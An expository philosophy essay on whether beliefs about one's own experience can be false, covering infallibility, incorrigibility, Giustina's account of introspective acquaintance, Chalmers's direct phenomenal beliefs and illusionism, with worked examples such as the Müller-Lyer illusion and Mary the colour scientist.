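# Can subjective experience be wrong? Experience and beliefs about experience

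## What could be mistaken when someone has an experience

Philosophers call a mental state a phenomenal experience if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee, feeling a pin prick or seeing red. People also form beliefs about these experiences, and whatever process produces those beliefs is usually called introspection. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether introspection can go wrong. René Descartes held in 1641 that even if he was dreaming and there was no light, he certainly seemed to see light, and that this "cannot be false". John Locke and David Hume held much the same view.

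According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, philosophers and psychologists now almost uniformly reject the idea that introspective beliefs cannot be false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists several recent philosophers who defend the idea for a narrow class of beliefs about present experience. The two reports are compatible. Some of the plainest evidence against the broad idea is that people are notoriously poor judges of their own jealousy and love, and the narrow version doesn't cover beliefs about those.

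### Five claims about one card

A woman looks straight ahead while a friend holds a playing card at the edge of her vision, where colour is hard to make out. She takes the card to be red. That one moment could lead her to make any of these claims:

1. The card is red.
2. I am having this experience.
3. It is an experience of red.
4. Its quality is private and non-physical.
5. I am, or have, a soul.

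Suppose someone sees a playing card at the edge of her vision and says, "The card is red." Her claim is about the card, so if the card is black, she is wrong, and she can find that out by turning her head. She can make this mistake without being wrong about anything in her own mind.

"I am having this experience" does concern her own mind, and it commits her to very little. The word "this" points at whatever is going on in her without describing it, so the claim fails only if there is no experience there to point at. (Illusionists think that if "experience" means phenomenal experience, the claim fails in exactly that way.)

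"It is an experience of red" keeps that commitment and also classifies the experience. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, points out that "red experience" can mean an experience with the quality that red things typically cause in normal members of the speaker's community. Someone born with her reds and greens swapped could look at a tomato, call her experience red in that sense, and be wrong, though she had overlooked nothing about how it felt. The woman with the card might also make a simpler mistake, such as picking the wrong word or calling an experience red when it had no definite colour. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, mentions a general argument for the possibility of such mistakes. The argument is that knowing any particular fact means applying general concepts to it, and people can misapply concepts. He did not think this settled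 the matter.

The same step from "this" to "this kind" applies to pain. In *Pain and Incorrigibility*, Langland-Hassan distinguishes whether a person is in pain at all from what kind of pain it is, and finds it much more plausible that people cannot be wrong about whether they are in pain. But he also sees how the possibility of error might extend from the kind of pain to being in pain at all. If someone can mistake a throbbing pain for a burning one, perhaps she can also mistake an intense itch for a sharp pain, and then she is wrong about being in pain.

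The claim "Its quality is private and non-physical" goes further still, because it is a theory about what the red quality is. Either part could be false on its own. Other people might in principle be able to find out exactly what her experience is like, or the quality might be a physical state of her brain. She could be wrong about both parts even if she is right that she is having an experience and right to call it an experience of red, and looking harder at the card would not help her find out.

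The claim about the soul is slightly different. A person could believe in souls without ever thinking about the colour red, so this belief does not strictly contain the others in the way that "an experience of red" contains "an experience". But someone who argues from experience to a soul, as Descartes did from his own thinking, also commits herself to the claims that experiences need an owner, that the owner is a thing in its own right, and that this thing is not the body. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

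Two people can therefore seem to disagree about whether "experience can be wrong" when one is thinking only of "I am having this experience" and the other is thinking of the soul.

### What a belief has that a headache may lack

A belief can be false because it has content, which is what the believer takes to be so. The content of the woman's belief about the card is that the card is red, so her belief is true if the card is red and false if it isn't. But having content is not enough to make a mental state true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* notes that hopes and desires also have contents, yet are not themselves true or false. If the woman has bet on red and the card is not red, her hope that it is red is unfulfilled, but it is not false in the way a belief would be.

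It is even harder to see how a headache could be false, though it can be dull or splitting and can last all afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad, who thought it more plausible to describe a headache as a "headachy" state of mind than to divide it into an act of sensing and an object sensed. If he was right, nothing in a headache could match or fail to match the facts.

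Not everyone accepts this, and some pains don't fit Broad's description well. A sudden jab in the back of the hand seems to be about a place. People who have lost a leg sometimes feel pain in the missing foot, and it is natural to say that the pain misrepresents their body. Langland-Hassan reports that many philosophers think the sensation of pain represents tissue damage. On that view, a phantom pain represents damage where there is no tissue. In *Is Pain Representational?*, Aydede (2023) says the broader view that perceptual experiences are representations is more or less dominant among philosophers of perception, though he argues against one version of it.

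Whether or not a headache can itself be false, the belief "I have a headache" has content, so it can be true or false like any other belief. Showing that headaches cannot be false would therefore not show that beliefs about them cannot be false.

### Being wrong about the world and being wrong about the experience

Visual experience is easier to describe as right or wrong than pain is. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length with a pair of short fins at each end. The line whose fins splay outwards beyond its ends looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. The lines still look unequal after a person measures them. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who used this persistence to argue that vision works largely independently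 of what a person knows.

Amir and Firestone reviewed the evidence and concluded that people almost certainly don't need to grow up among buildings with square corners to see the illusion, although some psychologists have suggested that they do. The illusion also appears in other animals, and in people who were blind from birth and later gained their sight. This makes it hard to treat the misleading look as an opinion learned from experience. The lines look unequal even to a person who firmly believes they are equal, so how they look to her must be different from what she believes about them.

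Many philosophers conclude that the visual experience itself is inaccurate. On their view, an experience, like a newspaper story, is accurate only if certain conditions are met, and here the lines do not meet them. Other philosophers think the only error is in the judgement a person makes based on the experience. They can point out that things without content, which can be neither accurate nor inaccurate, often mislead people. For example, a car in the driveway may convince a visitor that the neighbour is at home when she is out.

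Both camps are talking about an error over two lines on a page. The rest of the dispute is about a different error, which the blogger jacktlab illustrates in *Qualia realists* with an imagined "radical" version of Müller-Lyer. In this version, a person believes that the top line looks longer to her when it does not look longer to her. Measuring the lines would not reveal her mistake, because it is about how they look to her rather than how long they are.

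A woman who sees a playing card can be mistaken about the card or about her own experience. Suppose the card is black but looks red to her. Her experience has misled her about the card, but if she says "it looks red to me", she is right. Now suppose the card looks no particular colour to her, but she believes it looks red. She is wrong about her own experience, and would be just as wrong if the card were actually red.

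jacktlab admits to having once found the second kind of error incoherent, and many people react in the same way. How could it seem to her that the card seems red, if it does not seem red? Whether that reaction is sound or rests on two meanings of "seem" is one of the main things that philosophers in this area disagree about.

### Four kinds of security

Philosophers who think people have special authority about their own experiences have meant at least four things by it. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of introspection and are applied to the belief "the card looks red to me". For each kind of authority, with one exception, the last column describes a viewer who has only that kind.

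| Term | Definition | A case that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible | If she holds the belief, it cannot be false. | She is never wrong about how the card looks when she has a view, but often she has no view, and a clever sceptic can make her doubt the views she has. |
| Indubitable | If she holds the belief, she cannot doubt it. | She is unable to doubt that the card looked red. It looked no definite colour, and a scientist can prove it. |
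| Incorrigible | If she holds the belief, nobody else could show that it is false. | The card looked no definite colour and she has her own doubts, but no test that anyone could run would prove her wrong. |
| Self-intimating | If the card looks red to her, she knows that it does. | She never misses an experience of red, but sometimes she thinks she is having one when she is not, and other people can catch the mistake. |

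An infallible belief is also incorrigible, because nobody can show that a belief is false if it cannot be false. But an incorrigible belief may still be fallible, since it could be false without anyone being able to show it.

Self-intimation runs in the opposite direction from the other three. They start from a belief and guarantee something about it, while self-intimation starts from the experience and guarantees that the person knows of it. Alston makes the contrast exact with the traditional analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something when she believes it, has justification for believing it, and it is true. If she is infallible, her believing it is enough to guarantee the justification and the truth. If the experience is self-intimating, the truth is enough to guarantee the belief and the justification. (Alston's own word for this is "omniscience".)

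Lai (2006), in *A Defense of Incorrigibility and Self-Intimation*, discusses a less artificial example from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. In the middle of a battle, a soldier grasps the red-hot barrel of a gun, jerks his hand away and nurses it, and says afterwards that he was not aware of any pain. If he was in pain, the pain was not self-intimating. But he need not have had a false belief about it during the fighting, because he may have had no belief about it, so the case is not a counterexample to infallibility. Lai responds by weakening self-intimation so that it covers only what a person would notice if she paid attention.

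Alston argued that being unable to doubt something is no advantage in itself, since small children are often unable to imagine that their parents are mistaken. He therefore reserved the word "indubitable" for beliefs that nobody could have any grounds for doubting. In this sense, indubitability is stronger than incorrigibility. A brain scan that gave some slight reason to suspect the woman's report would make her belief dubitable, but the belief would still be incorrigible unless the scan could prove her wrong.

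The term "incorrigible" causes the most confusion. Alston, Richard Rorty and Daniel Dennett use it roughly in the table's sense, for beliefs that nobody else can correct. Chalmers, Langland-Hassan and Goldstick (2023, *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*) use it to mean infallible. Lai treats "incorrigible", "infallible" and "indubitable" as synonyms, and Alston found Thomas Nagel using "incorrigible" for what the table calls self-intimating. Rorty and Dennett both defended incorrigibility, so a reader who took them to mean infallibility would credit them with a far stronger claim than they made.

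### What experience might be, and four positions on error

Some of the disagreement about error depends on what people think an experience is. Phenomenal realism is the view that the felt qualities of experience, or qualia, really exist, whether or not they are physical. Chalmers uses the term more strictly, adding that nobody could work out those qualities from the physical facts by reasoning alone. Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, including experience. Dualism is the view that the mind, or at least experience, is not physical. Substance dualism adds a separate thing that has the experiences, such as a soul. A phenomenal realist can be either a physicalist or a dualist, so the woman can believe in the red quality without believing in anything non-physical.

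A philosophical zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal experience. If such a creature is possible, the physical facts do not determine whether anyone has experiences, and physicalism is false. Some physicalists reply that the description is incoherent once spelled out. Others accept that it is coherent but deny that such a creature is possible. A zombie duplicate of the woman with the card would also say "that looks red to me", because it would share all the physical causes of her saying it.

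Four positions on error have grown up around these distinctions, and a person can consistently hold the first two together:

- An experience is not a belief or a judgement, so it cannot be false, and only what people go on to believe about it can be.
- Some beliefs about present experience, usually the barest ones, cannot be false.
- Fallibilist realism: experiences and their felt qualities are real, but any belief about them could be false.
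- Strong illusionism: experiences have no felt qualities, and the belief that we have phenomenal experience at all is false.

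## The view that experience is not a belief and so cannot be false

Some people think the difference between a headache and a belief settles whether experience can be wrong. Their argument has three steps:

1. A mental state can be wrong about something only if it has content about that thing.
2. An experience has no content about itself.
3. So an experience cannot be wrong about itself.

All of this is compatible with the case of the woman who sees a black card as red. Her experience may misrepresent the card, as many philosophers think visual experiences sometimes do. The argument requires only that her experience is not also a description of itself.

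Even people who reject the argument often find it tempting. Suppose the woman decides that she can't trust any of her beliefs. The red quality is not one of her beliefs, so her doubt does not apply to it. She may be hallucinating a card that isn't there, but the hallucination still has the same red quality. If she says only that she seems to be seeing red, that seeming looks like the same red quality again. There appears to be no step between the quality and her awareness of it where an error could occur.

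However, the conclusion covers only the experience, and the woman's beliefs about it could still be false.

Some philosophers also think that experiences represent themselves. According to Uriah Kriegel, a conscious pain represents both itself and the body. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, distinguish two versions of this idea, only one of which seems to leave room for error. In that version, the pain represents itself as throbbing because it is throbbing, much as a thermometer reads 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees. A thermometer can be faulty, and perhaps a pain could be too. In the other version, the pain is throbbing because it represents itself as throbbing, so it cannot represent itself as throbbing when it isn't. Giustina and Kriegel adopt this second version but do not argue for it in that paper.

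### Hunger, anger and a mind without thoughts

The blogger Scott Alexander made a bolder claim during an argument about the blissful states that some meditators report. He said that people can't be wrong about their own experience, a claim he discussed in his 2022 essay *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?* On this view, someone who says she doesn't feel hungry may be telling the truth, or lying to impress her friends while she fasts, but she can't honestly think she isn't experiencing hunger when she is. This is a claim about what people believe, so the three-step argument does not establish it.

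Alexander's commenters objected that some people say they aren't hungry, wolf down a meal, and then say they hadn't realised how hungry they were. Alexander replied that such a person's body is hungry, with an empty stomach and low blood sugar, but she has no conscious feeling of hunger, so her report of how she feels is accurate. Similarly, when a man says he is no longer angry about his father but storms off whenever anyone mentions him, Alexander thinks that talk of the father triggers stress-related behaviour without making the man feel angry.

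A commenter called Linch offered a harder case. Meditation and some drugs can make people think that their minds are running faster and that time has slowed down, though a difficult mental task might show that they are thinking no faster than usual. Alexander separates how fast a person's internal clock feels, how fast it runs, and how fast the clock on the wall runs. The person can be right about the feeling and wrong about the internal clock. (He also mentions a study which suggests that people's minds run at normal speed and that they only remember events as having lasted longer. If so, their mistake is about a past experience.)

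Alexander admits that this move is "kind of tautological". Whenever someone describes an apparent error about experience, he can say that the person reported a feeling accurately and was wrong about something else, possibly another mental process. This makes the hunger case weak support for his claim. A doctor can measure the woman's blood sugar, but nobody in the story can check her feeling except by asking her. She may have felt no hunger until the food arrived, or she may have felt hungry all along and failed to notice. Both descriptions fit what she said and did, and Alexander would always choose the one in which she was right about her feeling.

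Two further cases made Alexander doubt his own claim. One comes from the writer Sam Harris, who describes a woman telling a Tibetan Buddhist master that she was enlightened and had not had a thought for over a week. The master proposed that everyone present wait for her next one. After a few moments she said doubtfully that something might have been a thought, and within another thirty seconds she had lost her confidence. Harris concluded that she had been thinking constantly about how free of thought her mind was. Alexander points out that a liar could have kept up the pretence, so she seems to have been sincerely mistaken.

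It is harder to split this case in two, because a train of thought is not like low blood sugar. It is usually part of what a person experiences. Alexander tries two ways of rescuing his claim:

- He had hidden an extra "the" in his essay, and he suggests that readers who missed it can truthfully say they did not consciously perceive it. The woman's thoughts may likewise have been unconscious, even though she would have noticed them at once had she paid attention.
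- Some drawings show a woman under a tree and, looked at differently, a bearded man. A viewer can take in every line without noticing the man. The meditator may have had her thoughts in full without noticing that they were thoughts.

Only the comparison with the extra "the" would save his claim. If the thoughts were unconscious, she was right that her experience contained no thoughts. If she experienced them but did not recognise them as thoughts, her belief that her mind was empty of thoughts was false.

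The story is also weak evidence against Alexander's claim because the master's request may have produced the thoughts she then noticed. In *Introspective Acquaintance*, Giustina revives a worry of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who observed that when a person tries to study his own anger, it has already subsided a little. Waiting for a thought could similarly alter a quiet mind, so thirty seconds of waiting may reveal little about the week before.

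Alexander's other troubling case is a man named Andres who speaks of seeing seven-dimensional objects on the drug DMT. Alexander is unsure what Andres means, but wouldn't believe the claim if Andres meant it literally. He can easily imagine that Andres saw some wavy lines and that his drugged brain added the conviction that they were a seven-dimensional object. Alexander could still say that Andres accurately reports the experience of believing he sees such an object. But then the claim that people can't be wrong about their experience guarantees only that someone who believes he sees seven dimensions does believe it.

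Alexander suspects that this view depends on a homunculus, an inner observer to whom the rest of the brain delivers its results. Such an observer could be deceived about the world but never about what it receives. Still, he is nervous about giving the view up. If he were extremely happy and someone told him that he only thought he was happy, he would feel that they were making "some kind of weird type error", though he says he can't justify that feeling.

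### Knowing a thing without judging it

Alexander runs into trouble because he is defending what people believe about their experience. Some philosophers have looked instead for a way of knowing an experience that involves no belief. They call it knowledge by acquaintance, and Bertrand Russell made the idea popular in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Anna Giustina's *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance* (2022) sets out Russell's version and defends part of it.

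Russell distinguished knowing truths, such as that the table is brown, from knowing things. A person is acquainted with whatever she is directly aware of, without any inference and without knowing any truth about it. Russell thought that when she looks at a table, she is acquainted with a patch of colour, which he called a sense datum. If she then learns that the colour is crimson and bright, she knows more truths about it, but she does not know the colour itself any better than when she first saw it.

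Giustina applies this to experiences such as pain. She calls a person's awareness of their own pain direct because it does not depend on any judgement and because no process, not even a causal one, comes between the pain and the awareness. Most philosophers who now speak of knowledge by acquaintance mean a belief that acquaintance produces. One of them, Brie Gertler, has objected to Russell that knowing an object seems to require thinking of it in some way. Giustina agrees with Russell that the acquaintance is itself the knowledge.

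Giustina's main argument starts from people who are born unable to feel pain. Someone could tell such a person that pain is unpleasant and makes people cry out, and could add any number of further facts, but the listener would still not know what pain feels like. She argues that the missing knowledge is not another fact that the speaker forgot to mention.

Giustina's opponents can agree that the listener has to feel pain and still say that what the listener then gains is a belief. Feeling pain gives the listener a new concept, which she can use to think "pain is like *this*". Giustina replies that the concept gets its content from what the listener learned by attending to the pain, so the listener learned it before she formed the concept. To support this, Giustina imagines creatures who can attend to their feelings but cannot form beliefs. If one of them has felt pain and another has not,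 she thinks the first knows something the other doesn't.

Giustina uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of information to explain how someone could learn something without learning *that* anything is so. If you get a text message saying that your kitchen window is smashed, you learn only that. A photograph of the window also shows how bad the damage is and which pane broke. Acquaintance with pain is supposed to be like the photograph, with more detail than any set of concepts could capture.

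### How acquaintance is supposed to avoid error

Photographs can mislead, so this comparison does not explain why acquaintance could not mislead. Giustina's *Introspection Without Judgment* provides part of the explanation. In her example, a woman has never tasted anything because of a fault in her taste buds. After she recovers, a friend feeds her a slice of papaya while she is blindfolded. She can't recognise the taste as papaya, as fruit, as sweet or even as a taste, yet she can attend to it. Giustina calls this primitive introspection, and contrasts it with reflective introspection, in which a person recognises her experience as one of a familiar kind.

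Giustina argues that people must be capable of primitive introspection because they acquire concepts of their experiences. To acquire a basic concept of elation, a person has to attend to her own elation. If she could do that only by using the concept, she would need to have it already. People would then have to be born with the concept, which Giustina finds implausible.

Primitive introspection can't misclassify an experience if it doesn't classify at all. Giustina and Kriegel argue that mistakes about experience always seem to come from classifying it. They describe a dental patient who takes the feeling of the drill for a dull pain, and later realises that it is only pressure. The feeling need not have changed when he changed his mind. They challenge sceptics to find a case where the mistake more plausibly lies in the person's bare awareness of the experience than in the concept she applied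 to it.

That challenge is hard to meet, but partly for the same reason that Alexander's claim was hard to refute. Anyone who describes an error has to say what the person took her experience to be, which already involves a concept, so the error can always be blamed on how she classified the experience. The lack of counterexamples therefore does little to show that bare awareness is reliable.

Another argument for the same conclusion concerns what acquaintance consists of. When a person sees a lemon, the lemon and her visual experience are separate things, so she could have a similar experience while hallucinating. In *Introspective Acquaintance*, Giustina says that a pain is part of the state of attending to it. Nobody could be in that state without having the pain, just as nobody could own a complete chess set without owning a king. If she is right, people cannot hallucinate their experiences.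 But she adds in a note that this does not rule out introspective illusion, in which a person attributes the wrong properties to an experience she really has.

Giustina notes that philosophers usually define infallibility as a property of judgements, so primitive introspection could at most have an analogous property. She leaves open whether it does.

### What cannot be false cannot be true either

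The three-step argument protects experience from error, but if an experience has no content about itself, it cannot be right about itself either. Its lack of error therefore doesn't show that it gives us knowledge about itself.

Giustina and Kriegel's self-representing experiences do have content, but their infallibility is limited in a similar way. Giustina and Kriegel call a representation infallible *de facto* if it describes independent facts and always gets them right, and infallible *de jure* if it determines the facts it describes. A novelist who writes that her heroine has green eyes is infallible *de jure*, since there was no earlier fact about the eyes that she could get wrong. They claim only *de jure* infallibility for awareness of experience, and they say that it is "no thanks to any special cognitive achievement".

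This matters because many philosophers wanted experience to provide a foundation for knowledge. Beliefs need reasons, those reasons seem to need further reasons, and it would be convenient if the chain stopped at something that could not be false. Wilfrid Sellars attacked this hope in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and philosophers often sum up the difficulty as a dilemma:

- If an experience has no content, it cannot justify a belief. A reason for believing "I am in pain" has to bear on whether that is true, and it is hard to see how something that represents nothing could do so.
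- If an experience has content, it can justify a belief, but its content could be false. It then needs a justification of its own, and the chain has not stopped.

Richard Fumerton, an acquaintance theorist, answers by accepting that the pain has no content. He says that a person's belief that she is in pain is justified when she is acquainted with the pain, with her thought that she is in pain, and with the match between them. On this view, the pain can help justify the belief without representing anything. Critics can ask how she could be aware of the match without judging that the thought matches the pain, since that judgement could be wrong.

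Giustina's example of a photograph suggests another answer. A picture of a smashed window is a good reason to believe that the window is smashed, even though it contains no sentences or concepts. So a state might support a belief without being anything like a belief. But a picture can be inaccurate, so if experience supports beliefs in the way a picture does, it might be inaccurate too, which is the other half of the dilemma.

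Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends a more modest position than Russell's and keeps judgement in her account of introspective knowledge. Judgements have content, so they can be true, and they can also be false unless something prevents it. Chalmers tries to explain what could prevent it by proposing that some beliefs contain the experience they are about.

Giustina and Kriegel claim that beliefs about experience can be secure, but not that they are infallible. On their account, a hungry person turns her attention to a feeling she was already dimly aware of, classifies it as hunger, and accepts that classification as her belief. She avoids the risks of inference because she infers nothing, but she can still misclassify the feeling. Giustina and Kriegel concede that they have not shown this step to be reliable, and therefore have not shown that beliefs about experience are generally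 justified. Their account only partly answers the worry behind Sellars's dilemma.

### Whether acquaintance can refute the illusionist

Strong illusionists think that introspection misrepresents experiences as having felt qualities. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2023) constructs a seemingly good argument against them from acquaintance, on Giustina's behalf, but concludes that it fails. The argument is that if nothing comes between a person and the felt quality of her pain, nothing can misrepresent it to her.

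An illusionist can say that people's sense of having direct access to their experiences is part of the illusion. People would be disposed to judge that they have such access whether or not they had it. The argument about acquiring concepts does not refute the illusionist, who can say that concepts of felt qualities don't refer to anything real. The philosopher François Kammerer has suggested that the illusion could arise from an innate concept of experience.

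Beghetto illustrates the deadlock with a story about a fraternity initiation. Students blindfold a freshman, tell him that a knife is about to touch his skin, and touch him with an icicle instead. He screams because he thinks he is in pain. Giustina could say that the freshman felt cold throughout and merely misjudged it. The illusionist agrees that he made a false judgement, but denies that there was also a felt quality of cold. Insisting on that felt quality assumes what the illusionist disputes.

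Beghetto then considers the possibility that primitive introspection is infallible only in practice, meaning that it never goes wrong in our world but could go wrong in some other possible world. The awareness and the felt quality must then be distinct, since otherwise they could never fail to match. Beghetto argues that they would also have to be distinct in our world, so the illusionist's story remains coherent.

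If primitive introspection is instead infallible in principle, meaning that it could not possibly be mistaken, Beghetto argues that there is no standard it could meet or miss, and so nothing for it to get right. Giustina says that tasting papaya teaches a person something that tasting a tomato would not. According to Beghetto, this makes sense only if there is a correct way for the taste to appear, and therefore also an incorrect way.

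This last argument requires too much, because the thought "I am thinking" is true even though it cannot be false when someone thinks it. Giustina also does not need there to be an incorrect way for papaya to appear. Nobody learns the taste of papaya by eating a tomato, because the tomato acquaints them with a different taste, and it can do that without misrepresenting anything.

But Beghetto's conclusion about the illusionist still holds, for a simpler reason. To contradict an illusionist, a person has to assert that felt qualities exist. That is a belief, and the fact that experiences are not beliefs doesn't show that this belief cannot be false. When Giustina considers doubts about whether acquaintance exists, she puts her thesis conditionally, saying that if people are acquainted with their experiences, that acquaintance is a distinct kind of knowledge. An illusionist can agree and still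 deny that anyone has such acquaintance. A realist who wants to refute the illusionist by appeal to infallibility therefore needs a belief about experience that cannot be false.

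## The view that some beliefs about experience cannot be false

Chalmers thinks that a few beliefs about experience cannot be false, because each of them contains the experience it is about. Most philosophers think the belief and the experience are separate, so either could occur without the other, and any such belief could be false. Chalmers agrees that nearly all beliefs people have about their experiences could be false, including "I am in pain". The exceptions are beliefs a person forms by attending to an experience while it lasts.

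### Mary and four ways of thinking about red

His argument uses a story that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision, but she has only ever seen black, white and grey. One day she sees a tomato and learns what it is like to see red. (Some philosophers think she learns no new fact and only gains an ability, such as being able to recognise red things by sight. Chalmers assumes that they are wrong.)

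Mary can now think about the quality of her experience using four different concepts:

1. The quality that red things typically cause in normal members of my community.
2. The quality that red things typically cause in me.
3. "This quality", meaning whichever quality I am attending to. Chalmers labels this concept E.
4. A concept of the quality as it is in itself, which Chalmers labels R and calls a pure phenomenal concept.

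If Mary's vision is normal, all four concepts refer to the same quality. They still differ, because she learns something when she combines R with any of the others. She learns that tomatoes cause R in other people, that they cause R in her, and that this quality is R. None of these beliefs is trivial in the way that "R is R" is.

Mary had the first two concepts before she saw the tomato. She could already believe that a tomato would give her mother a red experience. But for all she knew, that experience could have had any quality, as long as it was the one that red things usually cause.

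It is easier to confuse E with R. Chalmers imagines that Jill promises to show Jack her favourite shape, and then holds up a circle. Jack could think "her favourite shape is this shape" whatever she held up, but if he thinks "this shape is a circle", he has worked out which shape it is. Similarly, Mary can think of a quality as "this quality" whichever one she is attending to, whereas R specifies which quality it is.

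R is hard to put into words. People learn the word "red" from objects they can all see, so "red experience" naturally expresses one of the first two concepts.

### How an experience could be part of a concept

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers also imagines a physical duplicate of Mary whose experiences of red and green are swapped. When the duplicate sees her first tomato, she has the experience Mary would have if she looked at grass. She comes to believe that tomatoes cause that quality, which Chalmers labels G. The two women have identical brains and surroundings but different beliefs, and the obvious explanation is that their experiences differ.

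Chalmers considers two other explanations. What Mary believes might depend on neither her physical state nor her experiences, or it might depend on a faint mental image that accompanies her experience of red. In either case, we should be able to conceive of a woman who is physically just like Mary and has the same experience of red, but who comes to believe that tomatoes cause G. Chalmers doubts that we can. He admits that he has no conclusive argument, and adopts as a working hypothesis that the experience helps to determine what Mary believes.

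Chalmers pictures R as a concept with a slot. When Mary attends to the red quality, that quality fills the slot, and the concept refers to it. If a green quality had filled the slot, she would have had a concept of green. He calls any concept formed this way a direct phenomenal concept.

A direct concept lasts only as long as the experience that gives it its content. After Mary shuts her eyes, she still knows roughly what red is like, but she now uses what Chalmers calls a standing concept, which is usually less specific about the shade. Ross (2016), in *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism*, notes that some philosophers would not count R as a concept, because they think a person must be able to use a concept more than once. Chalmers replies that someone could form a concept moments before dying. While Mary has R, she can also misapply it to other things,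 for example by falsely believing that her sister is experiencing R.

Now suppose that Mary forms both "this quality" and R from a single act of attention, and thinks "this quality is R". Chalmers calls this a direct phenomenal belief, and it has to be true:

1. "This quality" refers to the quality that Mary is attending to.
2. The same quality fills the slot in R, so R refers to it too.
3. Mary believes that "this quality" and R refer to the same quality.
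4. So her belief is true.

Chalmers says that this is more or less true by definition. The claim that people have direct phenomenal beliefs does need an argument, and he compares Mary with her duplicate to support it.

### The beliefs that remain fallible

Chalmers's thesis does not protect any of these beliefs:

- **Ordinary beliefs about experience.** "I am in pain" and "I am having a red experience" usually apply a concept that the person already had, and Chalmers thinks they are almost certainly fallible.
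- **Negative beliefs.** Someone can be wrong in thinking that she is not having a certain kind of experience.
- **Beliefs that apply a direct concept elsewhere.** Someone might form R from the colour on the left of her visual field and then apply it to the colour on the right, which could be slightly different.
- **Beliefs that two direct concepts pick out the same quality.** If someone attends to two similar shades and takes them to be the same, she can have a true direct belief about each shade and a false belief that they match.
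- **Beliefs about whether a belief is direct.** Someone who isn't thinking clearly may use a standing concept and take it for a direct one.

If the colours on the left and right were the same, "The colour on the right is R" would be true, and Chalmers thinks it would arguably have the same content as the direct belief about the left. But it would still be fallible. The way a person forms a direct belief guarantees that it is true, and someone could form a belief with the same content in a way that doesn't.

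The thesis also doesn't imply that people know about all their experiences. People don't attend to most of them, and some may be too brief or too far in the background to attend to in the right way.

### Cold that seems hot, and a shade that isn't there

In a standard counterexample to infallibility, a woman expects something to burn her, feels something cold, and for a moment takes the sensation to be hot. Chalmers says that if she formed a direct concept, it was a concept of cold, because a direct concept gets its content from the sensation itself. Any direct belief she formed with it was therefore true. Her mistake was to classify the sensation using her standing concept of heat.

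This reply is consistent, but the true belief isn't needed to explain the woman's behaviour. She cries out because she thinks the sensation is hot, and nothing she says or does would reveal whether she also had a true belief about it. Scott Alexander protected his claim in a similar way, by finding something else for the hungry person to be wrong about. Chalmers has a stronger defence, because he argues independently that people form direct beliefs. But that argument is about someone who carefully studies a new colour, and a frightened woman may not form a direct belief in the moment before she realises her mistake.

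Chalmers's own example of Nancy is more awkward for him. She is looking at a square whose left and right sides are slightly different shades of red, and her experience contains both shades. She hasn't looked closely enough to notice the difference, and she tries to think about "this exact shade". Chalmers says that she picks out no shade, since nothing favours one side over the other. She may still form a concept where R would normally be, perhaps of a shade halfway between the two that her experience does not contain.

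Nancy's belief doesn't refute Chalmers's view, because it is not a direct phenomenal belief. A direct concept has to match a quality the person has picked out, and Nancy hasn't picked one out. But if she knew some philosophy, she might well think her belief could not be false.

If many beliefs are like Nancy's and seem just like direct ones, the thesis loses most of its interest. Chalmers compares the thesis with mathematics. Any true belief about arithmetic could not have been false, but this doesn't help someone who can't tell which of her beliefs about arithmetic are true.

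Chalmers suggests that Nancy's kind of failure may be the only kind. If so, whenever someone successfully picks out a quality and forms a concept from it in the usual way, the concept will match the quality. He could then identify the beliefs that cannot be false by how people form them, without specifying that they are true. He does not claim to have proved this, and none of his other arguments depend on the infallibility thesis.

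### Why Mary learns more than "I am here"

"I am here" is also very hard to get wrong, but only because it is true in almost any situation where someone could think it. A critic might suspect that "this quality is R" is hard to get wrong for the same reason.

Chalmers replies that Mary's belief rules out far more than "I am here" or "this is this", which rule out almost nothing. Her belief would be false if she were experiencing green, blue, or nothing, and she could not have ruled out those situations by reasoning alone, however much she knew about the brain.

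This is a good reply, but the comparison is still partly right. Before she saw the tomato, Mary could have worked out that any direct phenomenal belief she formed would be true, just as she could have worked out that she would be right whenever she thought "I am here". But she could not have worked out whether she would believe "this quality is R" or "this quality is G". So Mary does learn something from the tomato, but it is separate from the guarantee that her belief is true, which would also have held if the quality had been G.

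### Three other versions

Gertler asks her readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the feeling. She thinks that the judgement "this quality is present in me now" can be tied to the feeling directly, and not merely as an effect is tied to its cause. Her method is to be so cautious that someone looking at a speckled hen, for example, would no longer be inclined to believe that she is experiencing exactly 48 speckles. Gertler hopes that whatever the person is still inclined to believe will depend on the experience alone. Her main claim is that some judgements about experience are better justified than any judgement about the outside world. If a person learns that a mad scientist may have caused her pinching feeling, she has no reason to doubt that she has the feeling, but if she learns that he may have caused her to see a table, she does have a reason to doubt that the table is there.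 Gertler does not claim that people are infallible about their experiences in general, and she thinks that a guarantee of truth is not worth much by itself. If an evil genius controls a man's thoughts and makes him believe that an evil genius is controlling them, his belief is bound to be true, but he doesn't know that it is.

Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel defended what they called "limited phenomenal infallibility" in 2007. Stratman (2022), in *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, explains their view before attacking it. The belief must be about a present experience, and the person must think of that experience in terms of how it feels. She must also "bracket" everything else, including what usually causes such experiences and how she would classify them on other occasions. On this view, the blindfolded freshman who mistook an icicle for a knife is wrong if he thinks "I am in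 pain", but he can't be wrong if he thinks only that it feels like *this*. Horgan and Kriegel treat the speckled hen in the same way. Someone can miscount the speckles in her experience, but she can't be wrong that it has "this feature", however many speckles there are. (In their later paper, Giustina and Kriegel do not go this far.)

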